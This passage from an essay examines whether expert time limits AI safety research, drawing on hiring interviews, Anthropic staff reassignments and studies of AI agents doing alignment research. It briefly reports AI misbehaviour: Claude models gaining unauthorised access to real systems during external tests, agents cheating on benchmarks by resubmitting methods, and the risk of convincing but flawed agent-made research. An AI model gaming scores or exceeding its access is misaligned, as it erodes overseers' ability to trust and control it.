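Organisations described a somewhat different shortage in early 2024, when MATS conducted 31 interviews for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. The safety teams of leading AI companies had a backlog of experiments and mostly wanted experienced people to run them. Organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money, and those approaching 20 needed managers.

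One of the report's authors added in the online discussion that many interviewees wanted roughly 50 more people to run experiments, 10 to manage them and one or two to come up with new ideas. The author estimated that each additional manager makes room for five to ten more researchers, and that each research agenda could probably absorb over 100 researchers with enough managers and, less importantly, enough money. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, replied that management capacity would probably limit the team's growth.

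A shortage of managers is easier to fix than a shortage of research judgement. According to *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, organisations often hire good managers with little contact with AI safety. People who run experiments may need six months or more of extra training if they come from another field, and people with original ideas about AI safety are almost impossible to find outside it. An organisation that lacks managers could therefore hire some and grow within months, but it may have to wait years if it lacks people who can tell a promising research question from a poor one.

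The shortage may be moving towards the people who are hardest to train. In the 2025 interviews, organisations still strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly. But most technical organisations expected people who can open new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. These are predictions, and the ones made in the 2024 interviews conflicted.

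### What else could be scarce?

Some people who run training programmes think generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters, founders and others who keep an organisation running, are scarcer than researchers. The organisers of one programme for generalists report that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five are qualified. They expect research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, compared with about 300 from fellowships for other roles. They think the field already has more good ideas than it can put into practice.

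These organisers train generalists, so they have a stake in their conclusion, as MATS does in its own. Organisations also differ. The leader of one small research organisation told interviewers that a single hire, made through a personal recommendation, had solved its operations problem.

Generalists and experts can both be in short supply, and hiring one can relieve the shortage of the other. If four experts each spend ten hours a week on recruitment and budgets, an operations manager who takes over those tasks frees 40 hours a week, as much as one more expert would work. This only helps if the experts are doing administrative work that somebody else could do, rather than spending all their time on research and supervision.

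The same organisers argue that each additional researcher now adds less, especially outside the top tenth. The remedy depends on the cause. If new researchers achieve less because they wait for guidance, more experts would help. If the most obvious experiments are already finished, the field needs people who can find new questions. If the latest recruits are less able than earlier ones, better supervision may help only a little. A reader of the 2024 report suggested that 100 interpretability researchers would already be tackling most of the easy problems. A co-author disagreed because interviewees had described a large backlog of experiments. Neither had data on what an additional researcher produced.

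Much of the published work on hiring in AI safety comes from MATS and a few other organisations that train or fund researchers. Later articles often rely on the same interviews, so several articles that agree may amount to one piece of evidence.

### Surges that need little alignment expertise

Not everyone who joins a surge has to learn alignment research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a reassignment that began in early April 2026, after the security team concluded that the risks were growing faster than the company's defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

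Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic's improvements included cutting the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, blocking outgoing network traffic by default and retiring old infrastructure. An experienced engineer can do much of this without knowing how to study deception in an AI model, and these engineers already knew the company's code and tools.

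The reassignment shows that a company can move many engineers quickly and finish much of the work, by defined criteria, within about three months. It doesn't show how much help the engineers needed, because Anthropic doesn't say how many hours its security specialists spent helping them. Anthropic is also the only source for the result, and it doesn't list the criteria.

Anthropic acknowledges that its spring work also overlooked evaluations, above all those run by other organisations. In July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in another organisation's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. More engineers working through the same list of tasks wouldn't have corrected the oversight, because somebody had to realise that external tests belonged on the list.

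Anthropic had a clearer shortage of human judgement for vetting its training environments, the automatically scored tasks that a model practises on. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them and filter out or fix the faulty ones. Automatic checks flagged suspicious environments, such as those where a model could get a high score by cheating, but a person had to decide each case.

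This resembles the queue in the waiting-time formula, and Anthropic dealt with it partly by stopping new arrivals, freezing changes to the environments for about a month. It also had the people who built the environments test and fix them, and introduced a common specification. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms. Adding reviewers would have shortened the queue but might not have improved those decisions. Anthropic doesn't say how experienced the reviewers were, so the queue shows a shortage of human judgement but not necessarily of senior alignment researchers.

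A second reassignment more closely resembles a surge in alignment research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders.

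Moving team leaders along with their staff could ease the shortage of managers that people described in 2024. A leader who has spent years training models can already plan a project and spot a broken experiment. But she may be new to alignment and need help deciding which experiments are worth running. The move is too recent to show how much time it takes from the company's existing alignment researchers.

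The table below separates four kinds of surge work. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Work | What an experienced engineer already knows | What an alignment expert has to add | How the team can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to models and networks | Most of what the job needs | Very little | Automatic tests and attempted break-ins |
| Building tools that monitor AI agents | How to build reliable software and connect it to company systems | Which behaviour is dangerous | Tests on known cases, then expert review of unfamiliar ones |
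| Running experiments on a question that someone else chose | How to train models and fix errors | What would make the result convincing | Expert review of data, methods and conclusions |
| Choosing research questions | How long an experiment would take | Most of the judgement | Often only months later |

In 2025, interviewees at leading AI companies told MATS Research that turning safety research into working products requires senior software engineers, and that companies prefer to fill these jobs with their own staff. Part of the difficulty is reducing one kind of harmful output without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. In this work, knowledge of the company's systems can be scarcer than knowledge of alignment, so a senior alignment researcher from outside the company might need a mentor.

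### Can AI agents do the research?

Companies could also assign more of the work to AI agents, which don't need months of mentoring. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten well-known problems, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train the behaviour out of a small AI model, ran the training and shared their results.

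Several benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each problem. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model gave honest answers 40 percent of the time before training and 70 percent afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed across all the benchmarks. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so they had to improve on every benchmark. The rules also excluded any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

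The agents' top-ranked method for each of the ten problems also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method outperformed the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

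The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The 28 researchers also may not have represented the field's strongest people. But the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding computing costs, while one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200.

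In a further experiment, agents started from the researchers' ideas in 30 runs and from their own in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so an expert who spends an afternoon suggesting a direction may add little on problems like these.

Before the agents start, experts still have to choose the problem, find several good benchmarks for it and make sure the benchmarks measure what they should. Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to new tests. Benchmarks also have to change as models improve, and a new or rare problem may not have any.

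Good benchmarks greatly reduce the time needed to judge the results. The agents produced 1,601 methods. An expert who spent half an hour reading about each one would need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. With a ranking, she could read only the best method for each of the ten problems, which would take five hours. This depends on the agents not cheating to raise their scores. A separate AI check found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent, mostly agents that resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to cheat could manipulate the tests.

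In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder kind of task. Agents worked on the main questions from two research papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. An agent got six days, $3,000 for use of the AI model and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what it had written.

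The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faults in their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Both agents had started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

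Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why the agents did well in one and badly in the other. The tools around the model differed, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. Chen and colleagues' agents could see their scores rise or fall after every attempt. An agent working on an open question has to decide for itself what a failed experiment means, and newcomers usually ask an expert for help with that kind of judgement.

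Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with a different model and found nearly all the same faults, but they plan to test newer models, which may do better. Expert time limited even this measurement of how well agents do research, because each paper needed experts on that exact question who had to spend days on the review.

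Software teams already have more AI-written code than reviewers can read closely, and research could be harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents, even without deliberate sabotage, could produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then release a dangerous model, believing the research had made it safe. The paper doesn't measure how often such errors occur. If it's right, a short queue of unreviewed work could be a bad sign, since it might mean that experts were approving results they couldn't properly judge.

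AI agents have already made attention scarce at Anthropic, well beyond research. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that people use interactively. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many have started building tools to keep track of the agents instead. Hiring managers now put more weight on independence and judgement and less on technical knowledge, and junior positions make up a smaller share of technical hiring.

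This is one company's study of itself, and it covers all kinds of work. It suggests that with agents, the limit becomes judging the work rather than doing it. Junior staff may not be able to take over much of the judging. Interviewees told MATS Research that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is poorly designed, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later.

AI reviewers might save experts some time by screening out weak papers. In the trials by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that human experts raised later. But both papers in the trials were bad, so we can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one. Another AI reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts.

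### A team of ten experts

Suppose ten alignment experts each work 40 hours a week and spend half that time helping newcomers, which provides 200 hours of help a week. A funder then pays for 40 newcomers. The table uses three figures, from different settings, for the weekly help each newcomer needs: two hours, as in a research fellowship; six, close to the averages in the surveys of American employers; and ten, as Larson assumes for new engineers.

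| Weekly hours each newcomer needs | Hours 40 newcomers need | Newcomers the experts can fully help | If one more newcomer joins | If one more expert joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 100 | She gets full help | The team gains an expert's work but no room it needs |
| 6 | 240 | 33 | Everyone gets less help | About 3 more newcomers get full help |
| 10 | 400 | 20 | Everyone gets less help | 2 more newcomers get full help |

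With 40 newcomers, expert time becomes the limit once each newcomer needs more than five hours a week. At two hours, the team could more than double its intake before running out of expert time. At ten hours, it would have to leave half of the 40 funded places empty or give every newcomer half the help they need.

Over these ranges, the share of time that experts give matters less than the hours each newcomer needs, which nobody has measured in an alignment surge. Experts would have 100 hours if they gave a quarter of their time and 300 if they gave three-quarters. With 40 newcomers, experts aren't the limit at either share if each newcomer needs two hours, and they are the limit at both if each needs ten. The share changes the answer only in the six-hour case, where the newcomers need 240 hours in total.

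The expert time each newcomer needs probably depends on their work. Suppose 30 of the newcomers are engineers who move to security and need one hour a week from an alignment expert, while the other ten do alignment research and need ten hours each. Together they need 130 of the experts' 200 available hours, which leaves 70. The engineers would still need help from security specialists, who could become the limit. If all 40 did alignment research, they would need 400 hours, twice what the experts can give.

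AI agents can also change the answer, even if the team stays the same size. In the two-hour case, suppose each newcomer produces one result every two weeks, and an expert spends four hours checking it. If agents help each newcomer produce three results in that time, checking them takes six hours a week. The 40 newcomers then need 240 hours of expert time a week instead of 80, and a team that had 120 hours to spare is 40 hours short. An AI reviewer that correctly discarded two of every three results would bring the total back to 80 hours, but experts would first have to test it on both good and bad research.
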